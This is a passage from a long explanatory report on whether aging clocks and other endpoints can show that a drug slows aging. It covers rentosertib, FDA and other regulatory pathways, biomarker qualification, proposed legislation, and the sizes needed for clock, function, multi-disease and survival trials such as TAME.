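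The closest parallel to rentosertib's fading effect comes from a trial of therapeutic plasma exchange, in which a machine removed the liquid part of people's blood and replaced it with a solution of the protein albumin. Researchers randomly assigned generally healthy people, nearly all over 50, to one of three treatment schedules or a sham procedure. Each treatment schedule had 10 people, and one group also received antibody infusions. The team measured 35 epigenetic clocks. After three sessions, average readings had fallen by 2.61 years in the group that also received antibodies and by 1.32 years in the group treated once a month. After five sessions, no treated group differed significantly from the sham group overall, even though treatment had continued.

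People whose readings fell most at first also tended to see the largest rises afterward. The researchers suggest that the body may compensate for the treatment, but random error can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone's three readings, R₁, R₂ and R₃, differ only because of independent errors with variance σ². The first change and the second change share the middle reading, with opposite signs, so they are correlated even though nothing has happened:

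correlation of (R₂ − R₁) with (R₃ − R₂) = −σ² / 2σ² = −0.5

A middle reading that happens to be too low looks like a large improvement followed by a large relapse. The sham group did not show this pattern, which is some evidence that noise does not fully explain it. But a correlation of −0.5 is easy to miss in a small group.

### When several clocks agree

Borrus and colleagues propose three signs that a clock result is real: the low-noise clocks respond, the clocks that predict mortality or the pace of aging respond, and several clocks move in the same direction. Noise is a serious problem for a trial meant to detect a change of a year or two. They cite earlier work in which estimates from the original epigenetic clocks shifted by 0.9 to 2.4 years when the same person was retested, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 years for the improved versions.

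They looked for these signs after events that ought to make people biologically older: major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19. DunedinPACE and the improved versions of PhenoAge and GrimAge rose after all three. Overall, clocks for mortality or the pace of aging detected an increase in 16 of 18 tests, compared with only 3 of 18 for clocks for chronological age.

These rules are good for ruling out noise, and any trial that uses clocks should adopt them, but they are much less useful for separating aging from illness. The surgery study covered a single day, and earlier research had found that the rise in epigenetic age after such events is reversible. If an operation can raise a patient's epigenetic age overnight and recovery can lower it again, a drug that relieves a serious disease could satisfy all three rules without slowing aging.

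None of the trials described here showed that people whose clock readings fell went on to have less disease or live longer. Sehgal and colleagues say it is still unclear whether short-term changes in these readings lead to lasting health benefits. They add that nobody has established how large a change must be to matter to patients.

Researchers could test this by running the clocks on stored blood from large trials that have already measured disease and death. Comparing many trials would show whether treatments that change the clock more also help people more, as is true for bone density. Failed treatments would be as informative as successful ones, because a good surrogate should not improve when patients don't. Using finished trials would also avoid waiting decades for new results.

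### What should count as reversing aging

In a 2026 commentary in *Cell Metabolism*, Jesse Poganik, Vadim Gladyshev and other researchers tried to define what would count as convincing evidence that a treatment has reversed biological age. According to Öz, they want trials to measure both molecular changes and how well the body functions, and to check whether improvements last. They cite XPRIZE Healthspan, a competition that judges treatments by muscle, cognitive and immune function, as an example.

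Poganik gave Öz three questions to ask of any result: whether the researchers used the same measurement before and after treatment, whether the change persisted after treatment ended, and whether a different kind of measurement confirmed it. The commentary also warns about regression to the mean, in which an unusually high first reading is followed by a more typical one. A trial that recruits people because of their high clock readings would be especially prone to this, since some of them would look younger at the next test even without treatment.

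Combining molecular and functional tests makes sense because either can mislead on its own. Training can strengthen someone's grip without changing how the rest of the body ages, and molecular tests don't consistently detect the expected effects of exercise. The two can also conflict. If someone's molecular results look old but they still move and hear well, researchers who prioritize function would hesitate to call them biologically old, whereas those who prefer molecular tests might see an early warning.

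Poganik accepts saying that a particular biomarker was reversed by the equivalent of five years, but not that aging itself was reversed, because "aging as a process is unidirectional and cannot be fully reversed". Judged by his three questions, the rentosertib study used the same clocks throughout but had no blood samples from after treatment and no other type of clock to confirm the result.

It is reasonable to expect the effects of a drug that supposedly reverses aging to last after treatment ends, but not every geroprotector should have to meet that standard. Blood pressure drugs prevent strokes even though they stop working soon after people stop taking them. A drug that slowed aging only while people took it could likewise add years of healthy life, even though it would fail Poganik's second test.

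## What regulators accept and the proposals to change it

A company has to propose an indication before the FDA can judge its evidence. It then has to show, normally in controlled trials, that the drug has the effect claimed on its label and that the benefit outweighs the harm for the people who would take it. It must also be able to manufacture the drug reliably.

Doctors can diagnose high blood pressure with a cuff, so a company knows whom to enroll in a trial, and earlier trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. But everyone ages, and nobody has agreed on who would count as a patient. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), the summary of a public meeting, there is also no validated biomarker of aging and no accepted endpoint for a geroprotector. It is hard to choose the outcome a trial should measure without an agreed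 condition, and nobody can test whether a clock predicts an outcome that hasn't been agreed on.

The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA's work, hosted the meeting on May 27, 2026. Two organizations with a stake in the outcome paid for it. The XPRIZE Foundation runs the $101 million Healthspan competition, and ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, has committed up to $144 million to an aging program called PROSPR. The speakers therefore skewed toward people who want a route to approval. FDA staff shared their thinking, but nothing they said binds the agency.

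### No ban, but no precedent

No US law forbids the FDA to approve a drug for aging. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines drugs as products meant to treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A pill that slowed aging would fit the second part. The FDA's labeling rules are stricter, because they require a prescription drug's indication to refer to a recognized disease or condition, or to its symptoms. But a condition doesn't have to be a disease. For example, the FDA approves drugs to prevent pregnancy.

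The FDA has never recognized aging as a condition in this sense. According to *The Eyes Have It*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the agency has long held that aging by itself is not a disease that a label can list. The FDA could probably revise that position without new legislation. Justin Penzenstadler, who helps run the FDA office that reviews heart, blood, hormone and kidney drugs, told the meeting "I don't see any impasse", provided that a company clearly identifies a population and measures risks and benefits reliably (Reagan-Udall Foundation 2026, afternoon transcript).

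Setting a precedent is expensive, though, and Lisa Yanoff, deputy director of the same office, said that later companies benefit from whatever the first one works out with the agency. A small company might reasonably prefer to let another company go first.

Few people in the field seem to want aging declared a disease, even though that looks like a shortcut to drug approval. Jamie Justice, who runs XPRIZE Healthspan, described early results from a survey of senior investigators in the competition. About 90% rejected calling aging a disease, and a similar share preferred a framework based on measurable decline in function. 87% named the lack of an accepted surrogate endpoint as the biggest regulatory barrier. The investigators are competing for a prize that rewards better function, so they may favor functional measures more than other researchers do.

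### What FDA staff want a trial to measure

FDA staff agreed that a trial should show an effect on how people feel, function or survive, but they were less united about using survival as an endpoint. Steven Kozlowski, the agency's chief scientist, called mortality meaningful but impractical as an endpoint, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's morning transcript. Penzenstadler thought overall survival and disability-free survival were ready to use now. Alexander Fleming, a former FDA official, doubted that anyone could run a formal lifespan trial, while Sandra Kweder, also a former FDA official, thought shorter studies of survival deserved more work.

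Much of the discussion concerned intrinsic capacity, a measure that combines cognition, movement, the senses, psychological health and vitality. John Beard of Columbia University showed that it declines with age and predicts later death and dependence on care. Jeffrey Siegel, whose FDA office qualifies biomarkers and patient-centered measures, found it promising because its components matter to patients. But he wanted to know which condition it would measure, in whom, and how large a change would matter to them.

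Intrinsic capacity also has critics. David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine warned that composite measures are unconvincing if researchers can keep recombining their parts. An expert group convened by ARPA-H concluded that intrinsic capacity was not ready to be a surrogate or a universal primary endpoint, and preferred to measure each component separately for now. That seems wise, because a drug that improves grip strength but not memory should still get credit for improving grip strength.

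Aging clocks got less support. Siegel said it would take a long time to gather the randomized-trial evidence that a surrogate generally needs. Kozlowski said no clock has met that standard, though he valued clocks for exploratory research. David Glass, who leads research on aging at the drug company Regeneron, complained that epigenetic clocks are not related to anything "except for epigenetic clocks". He was exaggerating, since many clocks predict death, but he was right that a drug developer needs a biomarker that changes when the disease changes.

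Evan Mills, representing Olink, whose technology measured the proteins in the rentosertib study, said the company had been debating whether to sell clocks to the "worried well" or do the harder work of making protein measurements useful to regulators. He also asked whether the FDA would ever accept algorithms that use very many measurements, because nobody can currently win approval for a test that measures 5,000 things. That question would remain even if proteomic clocks predicted benefit perfectly.

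### Safety, dose and the wording of a label

Kweder noticed that the meeting's slides described safety mostly as "well tolerated", and said that was not enough. She would want to know a drug's unintended effects, how long someone has to take it to benefit, and whether they have to keep taking it. Xu and colleagues also described rentosertib as "well tolerated".

She also warned companies not to assume that a dose chosen for one indication will suit another. Rentosertib's best regimen for the lungs, for example, may not be the best one for aging. Joshua Diamond of GSK raised the broader problem of choosing a dose when the outcome takes years to appear. A clock might help with that choice even if it never supports an approval.

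Choosing the population is no easier. Diamond asked how to distinguish normal from abnormal aging. Andrew Brack, who manages PROSPR, doubted that one drug would suit both healthy and frail people. He compared healthy people to those who can prevent diabetes with diet and exercise, and frail people to those who need insulin to treat it.

Yanoff said that if a trial showed improvements in walking distance, aerobic fitness and a cognitive test, the FDA could approve the drug for improving those three things, but it would not "call that aging in a vacuum".

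She defended this literal approach with the example of cachexia, a wasting syndrome that also lacks a clear definition. To get a drug approved for cachexia, a company has to show effects on several aspects of it, such as appetite, body weight and physical function. Otherwise a company that measured only weight could make the same claim as one that tested all three. Cachexia is probably the best existing model for a broad aging claim. It suggests that the FDA might eventually accept such a claim for a drug that improved several kinds of function in the same people, but not for one that only changed a blood test result.

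### Starting with a disease

The surest route to approval is to develop a drug for an ordinary disease. A company usually meets FDA reviewers before it tests the drug in people, then files an investigational new drug application (IND) for permission to begin. It runs trials that measure an accepted endpoint, then applies to sell the drug for that disease. Fleming called such approvals stepping stones because the company can later seek approval for broader uses. Rentosertib is on this route in China.

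Life Biosciences, a company cofounded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, has taken the same route with a more radical treatment. Its gene therapy, ER-100, uses three proteins that control gene activity, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, to return damaged cells to a younger state. In January 2026 the company said it had FDA permission to test the therapy in people with glaucoma or NAION, a form of optic nerve damage (Fortune, 2026). The trial began in the first quarter of 2026, according to Longevity.Technology's *FDA clears first human trial of epigenetic reprogramming therapy*.

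*Life Bio's Trial*, a commentary on the longevity site Lifespan.io, took the decision as a sign that the FDA is open to rejuvenation technologies for recognized diseases. This is fair, but the FDA has only permitted a phase 1 trial, which mainly tests safety. Even success would show only that the treatment helps damaged eyes. The commentary also mentions the Plausible Mechanism Pathway, which the FDA launched in early 2026 to speed up highly individualized therapies. That pathway is a poor match for a drug that a company hopes to sell to millions of people.

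The main complaint about this route is the time and expense of seeking approval one disease at a time. Eric Morgen of BioAge Labs told the meeting that a series of separate approvals takes so long that companies capture little of a geroprotector's value. Jill Lee of Novo Nordisk said her company was proving the benefits of its obesity drugs one indication at a time and would like more efficient trials.

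### Whether approvals for aging have already begun

Some advocates think the argument about indications is out of date because the FDA has already started approving aging therapies. In a talk summarized in *FDA Approvals of Aging Therapies Have Started*, by the software company Collaborative Drug Discovery, a Dr. Pfleger presented diseases including Alzheimer's, kidney disease and pulmonary fibrosis as products of shared mechanisms such as cellular senescence and chronic inflammation. On that view, a drug that acts on one of these mechanisms is an aging therapy, whatever its labeled indication.

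SGLT2 inhibitors are the best evidence for this. Doctors first used them for type 2 diabetes, and the FDA later approved some of them for heart failure and chronic kidney disease. The geroscience hypothesis predicts that one drug can help with several diseases of aging in this way. At the May meeting, Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine gave SGLT2 inhibitors 12 out of 12 on his scale for rating possible geroprotectors, partly because they had reduced mortality by about 40%.

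Kozlowski answered that no treatment is approved for an aging indication. The FDA has for decades approved drugs that act on mechanisms involved in aging, but each approval rests on trials in people with a particular disease, and no label covers people who have none of those diseases. The FDA has not found that any of these drugs slows aging, because no company has proved it to the agency. The definition of an aging therapy is also too broad, since almost any arthritis drug could meet it.

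### Claims about function and prevention

A company can also seek approval for a drug that preserves a function that declines with age. Kozlowski suggested describing the goal as reducing frailty or preserving mobility, not treating aging. Sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, is an obvious candidate, but Glass's experience with it is discouraging. He said many muscle drugs had failed because of walking and stair-climbing tests, whose results depend on motivation. In one trial, the benefit was clear at a single site but could no longer be distinguished from random variation when the company added sites around the world.

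Glass argued that the FDA should accept preserved muscle mass as a benefit, since nobody disputes that losing muscle makes people weak. But a fluoride trial described in *Proxy Praxis*, the Institute for Progress' account of how the FDA validates surrogates, is a good reason to hesitate. Fluoride increased patients' bone density but did not reduce their fractures, because the denser bone was also more brittle. A drug could likewise preserve muscle that doesn't work well. Glass also suggested collecting data on how people move at home over two or three months, which would deal with the noise without assuming that preserving muscle helps.

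Trials of drugs to improve immune function also show the risk of choosing a poor endpoint. Joan Mannick of Altos Labs described studies in which low doses of drugs that inhibit mTOR, a protein involved in nutrient sensing, improved older people's responses to flu vaccine and reduced respiratory infections. A later trial counted respiratory symptoms instead of laboratory-confirmed infections, and failed. The Reagan-Udall Foundation attributes this partly to the endpoint, which picked up many symptoms unrelated to infection. The drug may also have been less effective than it first appeared.

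Prevention claims have firmer precedents. The FDA already approves drugs to reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2015, its staff met the planners of TAME, a proposed metformin trial, and discussed extending the idea to several diseases at once. Fleming recalled that Janet Woodcock, who used to run the FDA's drug center, asked in 2019 what would be wrong with reducing the risk of multiple chronic diseases. In 2023, the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, also seemed open to the idea but said outside groups would have to develop the endpoints first (Citeline's *‘Anti-Aging’ R&D* (2023)).

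The difficulty is that such trials must be large. Fleming said one trial needed about 16,000 obese people at high cardiovascular risk to detect a benefit within five years. Healthier people have fewer heart attacks, so a trial in them would have to be larger or longer. Lee pointed out that even prediabetes, which doctors routinely diagnose, has no regulatory definition.

### Accelerated approval

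For serious conditions, the FDA can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The drug has to offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, and the company has to confirm the benefit in further trials. If those trials fail, the agency can withdraw the approval.

Siegel gave the example of MASH, a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. The FDA accepts improvement in biopsied liver tissue as a reasonably likely surrogate, and companies are now trying to replace biopsies with noninvasive tests. Researchers have spent years recording how liver stiffness relates to later cirrhosis and other complications. Siegel thought aging researchers could pool resources for similar studies once they agree on the condition they are studying.

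Long cohort studies support clocks, so this route has some basis. But Kozlowski said that no aging biomarker has reached even "reasonably likely" status. Siegel explained that correlations with later outcomes are weak support by themselves, and that evidence that a biomarker is on the causal path of a disease would help. Protein clocks are weak on this point because some of their proteins may accompany aging without causing it.

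Brack proposed frailty as a route to approval. Frailty is serious and has no good treatment, and he estimated that only about 40% of frail people survive five years. A company might enroll patients with low intrinsic capacity and use an early improvement as its endpoint. He admitted he was thinking aloud, and the Reagan-Udall Foundation says this is not yet an established route for geroprotectors.

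Accelerated approval could one day help a drug for frail people reach the market sooner, but it couldn't do so for a geroprotector meant for healthy 60-year-olds, because they don't have a serious condition. Insilico doesn't need an aging clock to get rentosertib approved for IPF, since regulators already accept FVC as an endpoint for that disease.

### How a biomarker qualifies

Companies usually persuade the FDA to accept a biomarker for one drug at a time. Congress created a public alternative in 2016, in which the agency "qualifies" a biomarker for a stated purpose and any company can then use it. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* describes three stages:

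1. The applicant submits a letter of intent, which names the biomarker and its proposed use. The FDA aims to review it within three months.
2. The applicant submits a qualification plan, which sets out the existing evidence and how to fill the gaps. The target is six months.
3. The applicant submits the full evidence, and the FDA aims to decide within 10 months.

The agency often misses these targets. Friends of Cancer Research's *Data-Driven Insights*, an analysis by a patient advocacy group, found a median of 13.4 months to review letters of intent submitted under the current guidance, and 14 months to review a qualification plan. Applicants working on surrogate endpoints took a median of 47 months just to develop the plan. Adding the FDA's target for the last stage gives a rough total:

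13.4 + 47 + 14 + 10 ≈ 84 months

That is seven years, not counting the time needed to assemble the final evidence. The medians come from different and mostly small sets of projects, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. But a clock that entered the program in early 2027 would be unlikely to finish it before 2034.

Bone density, the only surrogate to complete qualification, took longer. Academics began the project in 2013 and pooled data on more than 150,000 people from 50 randomized trials, according to the Institute for Progress. They spent years tracking down datasets that had changed hands as companies merged. They submitted their letter of intent in 2018, and the FDA qualified the measure in December 2025. All the evidence had existed from the start. The project cost about $2 million, while a single large fracture trial can cost $500 million or more.

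The case for aging clocks is much weaker, because nobody has run those 50 trials. There are also dozens of clocks, so an applicant would have to pick one, fix its formula and laboratory method, and show that it works for a specific purpose. Glass suggested that drug companies agree on a signature of about 15 proteins from UK Biobank and each test it in their own trials. That would be a sensible start, and if the signature failed, the companies would find out fairly cheaply.

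No aging clock has qualified, and there is no sign that one has entered the program, though that is harder to rule out. The Institute for Progress counts five surrogate endpoints in the program: bone density, two projects on liver stiffness, a composite measure for drugs that suppress the immune system, and one it doesn't name. The FDA's public database lists only submissions it has accepted, so a letter still awaiting a decision would not appear there. One PROSPR team has begun a submission for an intrinsic capacity score, but that score measures function and goes through a separate program.

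A company may not need qualification. In July 2025 the FDA let Entera Bio use bone density as the endpoint of its phase 3 osteoporosis trial, five months before the agency qualified the measure. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) notes that negotiating privately with the FDA can be faster and keeps a company's data confidential, but that the result generally applies to one drug. If a clock ever supports an approval, the first case could easily come from such a negotiation.

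### Two proposals for Congress

The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, an advocacy group, wants Congress to make it easier to develop one drug for several diseases. In June 2026 it proposed a Multi-Disease Therapeutic Designation (*The Multi-Disease Therapeutic Designation*, 2026). A drug would qualify if it acted on mechanisms common to two or more serious age-related diseases and early human evidence suggested it could help with them. The company would get early and intensive advice, access to senior officials, and one team drawn from the relevant review divisions. The FDA would also have 18 months to publish draft guidance on endpoints for multi-disease prevention.

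Rentosertib probably wouldn't qualify yet, because IPF is the only disease on the list for which it has evidence from patients. Chronic kidney disease is also listed, but the drug has reduced kidney scarring only in mice. The clock results wouldn't make up for the missing patient evidence, since the proposal refers to "qualified" aging biomarkers and there are none.

In July the group published a narrower plan, the Multi-Disease Prevention Designation (Alliance for Longevity Initiatives' *The Multi-Disease Prevention Designation* (2026)). It covers only programs that aim to prevent, or reduce the risk of, two or more listed diseases, and it explicitly creates no indication for aging or "healthspan". A typical program would run a single five-to-seven-year trial in older adults who already have several conditions. A trial that treats existing IPF, such as rentosertib's, would not qualify.

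The July paper reuses much of the June paper's text but doesn't mention the designation proposed in June, so it is unclear whether the group has replaced that proposal or wants both. The July plan is easier to defend because it involves FDA recognition for trials that measure disease, not for a new category of drug.

Neither plan had bill text by July 2026. The group hopes to attach its proposal to PDUFA VIII, the law that would renew the fees drug companies pay the FDA. The FDA and industry finished negotiating their part in May. The package is due in Congress by January 2027, and lawmakers have to pass it by September 30, 2027. According to the July paper, the FDA could do much of this by itself, through guidance or internal changes.

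A designation wouldn't directly weaken the standard for approval, since both plans require the usual proof of safety and effectiveness for each indication. The July paper is less clear on this, though. It says labels would be based on validated clinical endpoints, but also suggests that intrinsic capacity scores could replace trials that take decades. ARPA-H's own expert group doesn't think the measure is ready for that use.

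The FDA's workload is a more serious concern. The group says its June plan fits within existing staffing and calls the July version "workload-neutral". But in December 2025, FDA representatives told a stakeholder meeting that staff shortages were already delaying biomarker qualification because experts from other divisions were unavailable, Pink Sheet reported. Giving every designated drug a team drawn from several divisions would require the same experts.

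The June plan could also be overused, because it accepts any hallmark of aging as a shared mechanism. Chronic inflammation is a hallmark, so the makers of many ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs could apply. The group replies that the FDA could refuse weak requests, but the agency would still have to read them and answer within 60 days.

Even without these problems, a designation might not change much. Yanoff told companies to bring specific proposals now and said they would be surprised how often the answer is yes. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives points to Breakthrough Therapy, an existing designation for promising drugs, and counts 374 approvals among more than 600 designations. The FDA grants that designation to drugs that already have strong early results, which makes the record less impressive. Better coordination would save companies time and money, but it can't provide the missing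 evidence that a drug slows aging.

### Drugs to extend dogs' lives

The July paper also argues that the FDA already has a working model in its veterinary center. Loyal, a US company developing drugs to extend dogs' lives, is using a route called expanded conditional approval. To get it, a company has to prove that a drug is safe and show a "reasonable expectation" that it works. The company can then sell the drug for up to five years while it finishes proving that the drug works. Loyal has announced that the FDA accepted its effectiveness case for two drugs, one for large dogs in 2023 and one for older dogs in 2025.

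This is a precedent in that FDA staff have been willing to evaluate longer life as a drug's purpose. But it applies poorly to people, because dogs' lives are short enough for a company to finish a survival trial within a few years, and US law on human drugs has no equivalent to this kind of conditional approval. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives says its plan adapts the veterinary approach, but the plan omits the provision that lets Loyal sell a drug before it finishes proving that the drug works.

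A separate proposal from the Kitalys Institute, which Fleming leads, comes closer. It would give provisional approval to drugs that address two or more age-related diseases and require stronger evidence over time. That would help companies pay for long trials, but they would also be selling drugs to fairly healthy people before anyone knew whether the drugs worked.

### Regulators outside the United States

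The World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-11, doesn't oblige regulators to approve drugs for aging, though it is sometimes mistaken for a route to an aging indication. It includes a code for "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", which the organization adopted after critics objected to an earlier entry for "old age". Beard cited the code as a sign that the concept of intrinsic capacity had succeeded. The code is listed among symptoms and clinical findings, not diseases, and doctors use such codes to record patients' health. Sarcopenia also has a code, but Yanoff still wasn't sure that it had a unified definition.

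The European Medicines Agency is in much the same position as the FDA. European law also counts products that modify the body's functions as medicines, but companies still have to apply for a specific indication. The agency has published advice on tests of physical frailty, mainly for describing older people when they enter a trial. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives says European regulators have begun to engage with multi-disease prevention through programs such as PRIME, which offers early support for medicines that address unmet medical needs. The group gives no example of a drug for aging in PRIME, and it has a reason to make Europe sound further ahead because it is warning that the United States could lose its lead.

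China's rules matter most for rentosertib because its phase 3 trial is taking place there. Chinese law defines drugs as products that prevent, treat or diagnose disease or purposefully regulate bodily functions, and requires them to have specified indications or functions. As in the United States, a geroprotector could meet the legal definition of a drug, but the definition doesn't create an indication for one. The National Medical Products Administration, China's drug regulator, can conditionally approve drugs for serious diseases that lack effective treatment when early data show that the drug works and predict its clinical value. This pathway might help a drug for IPF, but not one for healthy people.

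If the phase 3 trial succeeds, rentosertib's first approval would most likely be in China and for IPF. That approval would not automatically carry over to the US. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose application relied on a trial run entirely in China, and asked for a trial that better represented American patients. Insilico's planned US trial therefore matters even if the Chinese results are excellent.

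Fleming wanted regulators to take up aging through the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes shared guidelines for drug development and includes the American, European and Chinese regulators. With a common guideline, companies would not have to negotiate a different endpoint in each country, but the people writing it would first have to agree on what a trial should measure.

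## Trial designs that could show a drug treats aging

In Zhavoronkov's blueprint, a company first adds aging biomarkers to one of its ordinary disease trials. They serve as exploratory endpoints, which can suggest hypotheses but don't determine whether the trial succeeded. If the drug looks promising, the company tests it in a dedicated study of aging. To get an endpoint that regulators accept, it then tries to qualify a biomarker or agree on a composite clinical endpoint, which combines outcomes such as heart attacks, cancer and death.

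Adding clocks to a disease trial is fairly cheap, because the trial already has patients, a placebo group and blood draws. Garth suggests that this design may matter more than the younger readings, and she is probably right. If many companies collected clock data in phase 3 trials, which often run long enough to record hospital stays and deaths, researchers could check whether the drugs that lower clock readings also help people. But because everyone in a disease trial has the disease, only the dedicated study can distinguish slower aging from a treated disease, however many patients the disease trials enroll.

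### Consent and data obstacles

Zhavoronkov's replies to the reviewers also show the problems a company faces when it applies aging clocks to a trial it designed for another purpose. Insilico did not legally control the blood samples or the data, so it could not add patients to the 42. The deposited dataset contained only each person's protein levels, FVC and age. When a reviewer asked the team to adjust for sex and disease severity, Zhavoronkov first answered that data rules made both unavailable.

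He later got written permission from the organization that collected the data to report sex, body mass index and the more serious adverse events. Adding sex and body mass index to the models barely changed the results. He doesn't list disease severity among the released variables, which would have been the most useful one for judging whether the clocks had tracked the condition of the patients' lungs.

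The consent rules caused a different problem because they affected which patients entered the analysis. A company could avoid most of this at little cost by asking everyone at enrollment to consent to protein and DNA analysis, long-term storage and later retesting. Some people would still refuse, but a refusal before the first dose can't depend on how the drug affected the person, so it would distort the comparison much less.

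### How many people each answer takes

Clocks are attractive mainly because they make trials small. The illustrative calculations here assume 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting a real effect) and the usual two-sided 5% significance level.

Suppose a drug lowers predicted age by three years more than a placebo does, and the changes in individual people have a standard deviation of five years. The number of people needed in each arm is:

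n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.282)² × 5² / 3² ≈ 59

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 1.282 from the power. The trial would need 118 people, 59 in each arm, whereas the groups in the rentosertib analysis had nine to 11 each. Because the formula squares the difference, smaller effects require much larger trials, and detecting a one-year difference would take 526 people per arm.

Now suppose the trial counts events, such as a first serious disease or death, and 5% of untreated people have one each year. To detect a drug that cuts the rate by 20%, the trial needs:

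events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 844

Over four years, about 18.1% of the placebo group and 14.8% of the treated group would have an event, an average of about 16.5%. The trial therefore needs about 5,100 people:

people = 844 / 0.165 ≈ 5,100

A real trial would need more participants because some people drop out or stop taking their pills. Even without that increase, the event trial is more than 40 times the size of the clock trial.

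The smaller trial would prove that the drug lowers a clock's reading, but not that anyone avoided a disease, stayed stronger or lived longer. It would also provide much less information about rare harms. If no treated person suffered a particular injury, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its risk at about 5% with 59 treated people, compared with roughly 0.1% with 2,550.

Trials that count only deaths need the same number of events but usually far more people. If 1% of participants died each year, a trial would need about 24,000 people to show a 20% reduction in deaths over four years. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that Allison still considers lifespan the most credible endpoint. In his rodent experiments, counting deaths over a short period in very large groups produced much the same result as waiting for most of the animals to die, and he thinks large human trials could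 work the same way. Enrolling older people would reduce the number of participants needed, because more of them die each year, but the result might not apply to people in their fifties.

| Design | Participants | Main measurement | Rough size and length | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease trial with added clocks | Patients with one disease | The disease's usual endpoint | Dozens to hundreds of people, 12 weeks to a year | The drug treats that disease |
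| Clock trial | People without the disease | Change in predicted age | About 120 people, several months | The drug lowers a clock's reading |
| Function trial | Older adults, healthy or in early decline | Strength, walking, cognition | 200 to 726 people, often about a year | The drug improves the functions measured |
| Multi-disease trial | Adults over 65 | First of several diseases, or death | 3,000 to 5,000 people, four to six years | The drug delays age-related disease |
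| Survival trial | Older adults | Deaths | 5,000 to 24,000 people, about four years | The drug lengthens life |

At the May 2026 meeting, Stephen Kritchevsky of Wake Forest University ranked possible outcomes by how much they would interest the FDA, and those that would interest it most were also the slowest and most expensive.

### TAME

The best-known multi-disease design is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug with decades of safety data, so it is easier to justify giving it to people who aren't very sick. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* describes TAME as a planned six-year trial of more than 3,000 people without diabetes, aged 65 to 80. *Translating Senotherapeutic Interventions into the Clinic with Emerging Proteomic Technologies* reports 14 participating institutions.

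*Metformin directly targets the H3K27me3 demethylase KDM6A/UTX*, a laboratory study, also outlines the metformin trial, which would enroll people who already have one age-related condition. Investigators would measure metformin's effect on a composite of cardiovascular events, cancer, dementia and death, and on tests of function. Enrolling people with an existing condition should raise the event rate and keep the trial smaller.

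At the 5% event rate used above, 3,000 people would have about 710 events in six years, giving TAME roughly an 84% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. But a drug that only prevented heart attacks could also succeed on the composite outcome. To argue that metformin slowed aging, the investigators would want to see several unrelated diseases become rarer. If the events split evenly among the four main outcomes, each would have fewer than 180, too few to reliably detect a 20% reduction in any one of them.

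TAME would also help researchers judge aging biomarkers. Its planners chose a short list of blood proteins to measure, including IL-6, an inflammatory signal, and cystatin C, a marker of kidney function. Because the trial would record diseases and deaths in the same people, researchers could see whether metformin's effect on the proteins matched its effect on health.

Metformin has become a less certain choice of drug. *Lifestyle and Metformin Interventions and Risk of Multimorbidity in Adults With Prediabetes* (2026) used Medicare claims to follow 1,173 people from the Diabetes Prevention Program, which had randomly assigned people at high risk of diabetes to metformin, a placebo or a lifestyle program. That trial began in 1996, according to NIH's *For adults with prediabetes, lifestyle intervention lowered risk*. By the end of follow-up, 85% had at least two chronic conditions. The lifestyle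 group developed multiple conditions at a 21% lower rate than the placebo group. The metformin group's rate was 9% lower than the placebo group's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The metformin result doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The data fit anything from a reduction of about a fifth to a slight increase, and people in the placebo group who developed diabetes may well have taken metformin too, which would have narrowed the gap. But if the true reduction is 9%, TAME is far too small:

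events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / (ln 0.91)² ≈ 4,700

The trial would need more first events than it has participants. The lifestyle result is more encouraging for TAME's design because it shows that a treatment can delay the buildup of several diseases and that a trial can detect the delay. The study offers the best support for TAME's endpoint, but it could also persuade funders to drop TAME's drug, metformin.

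Funders have not yet paid for a trial of this design with any drug. By 2019, Barzilai had persuaded the FDA to accept the design and had raised a large part of the money from the American Federation for Aging Research and private donors, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, an article on Lifespan.io. In March, Leslie (2026) reported in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* that the trial had never started because it lacked funds. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, a paper on how such drugs might reach healthy people, puts the cost at about $50 million and attributes the delay to that cost.

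The paper attributes this partly to metformin's price. The drug is off patent and costs little more than aspirin, so no company would earn much from a positive result, but many would benefit from the precedent. *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials* calls TAME a possible model for testing other approved drugs and says it could lead to aging, "or at least multimorbidity", becoming an indication. Companies with patented geroprotectors therefore have a reason to hope someone else funds the trial. At about $17,000 per participant, it is not extravagant and is a good candidate for public money, though a funder starting today should compare metformin with SGLT2 inhibitors before committing.

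### Trials that measure function

Function trials are cheaper because every participant contributes a measurement, whether or not they get sick. At the May meeting, Justice said 789 teams from 73 countries had registered for XPRIZE Healthspan, and 65 teams with early human data had applied for its finals. She expected at least 10 to begin one-year trials in 2026. The organizers are building a shared biobank and data system so that researchers can compare treatments using the same measurements.

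The candidate treatments vary a lot. Stealth BioTherapeutics has finished a study of elamipretide, a drug that acts on mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy. The study tested knee strength, walking distance and cognition. It was open-label, meaning that participants knew what they were taking, which can bias tests that depend on effort. A team in San Antonio is testing low-frequency ultrasound in people for the first time, in a small study.

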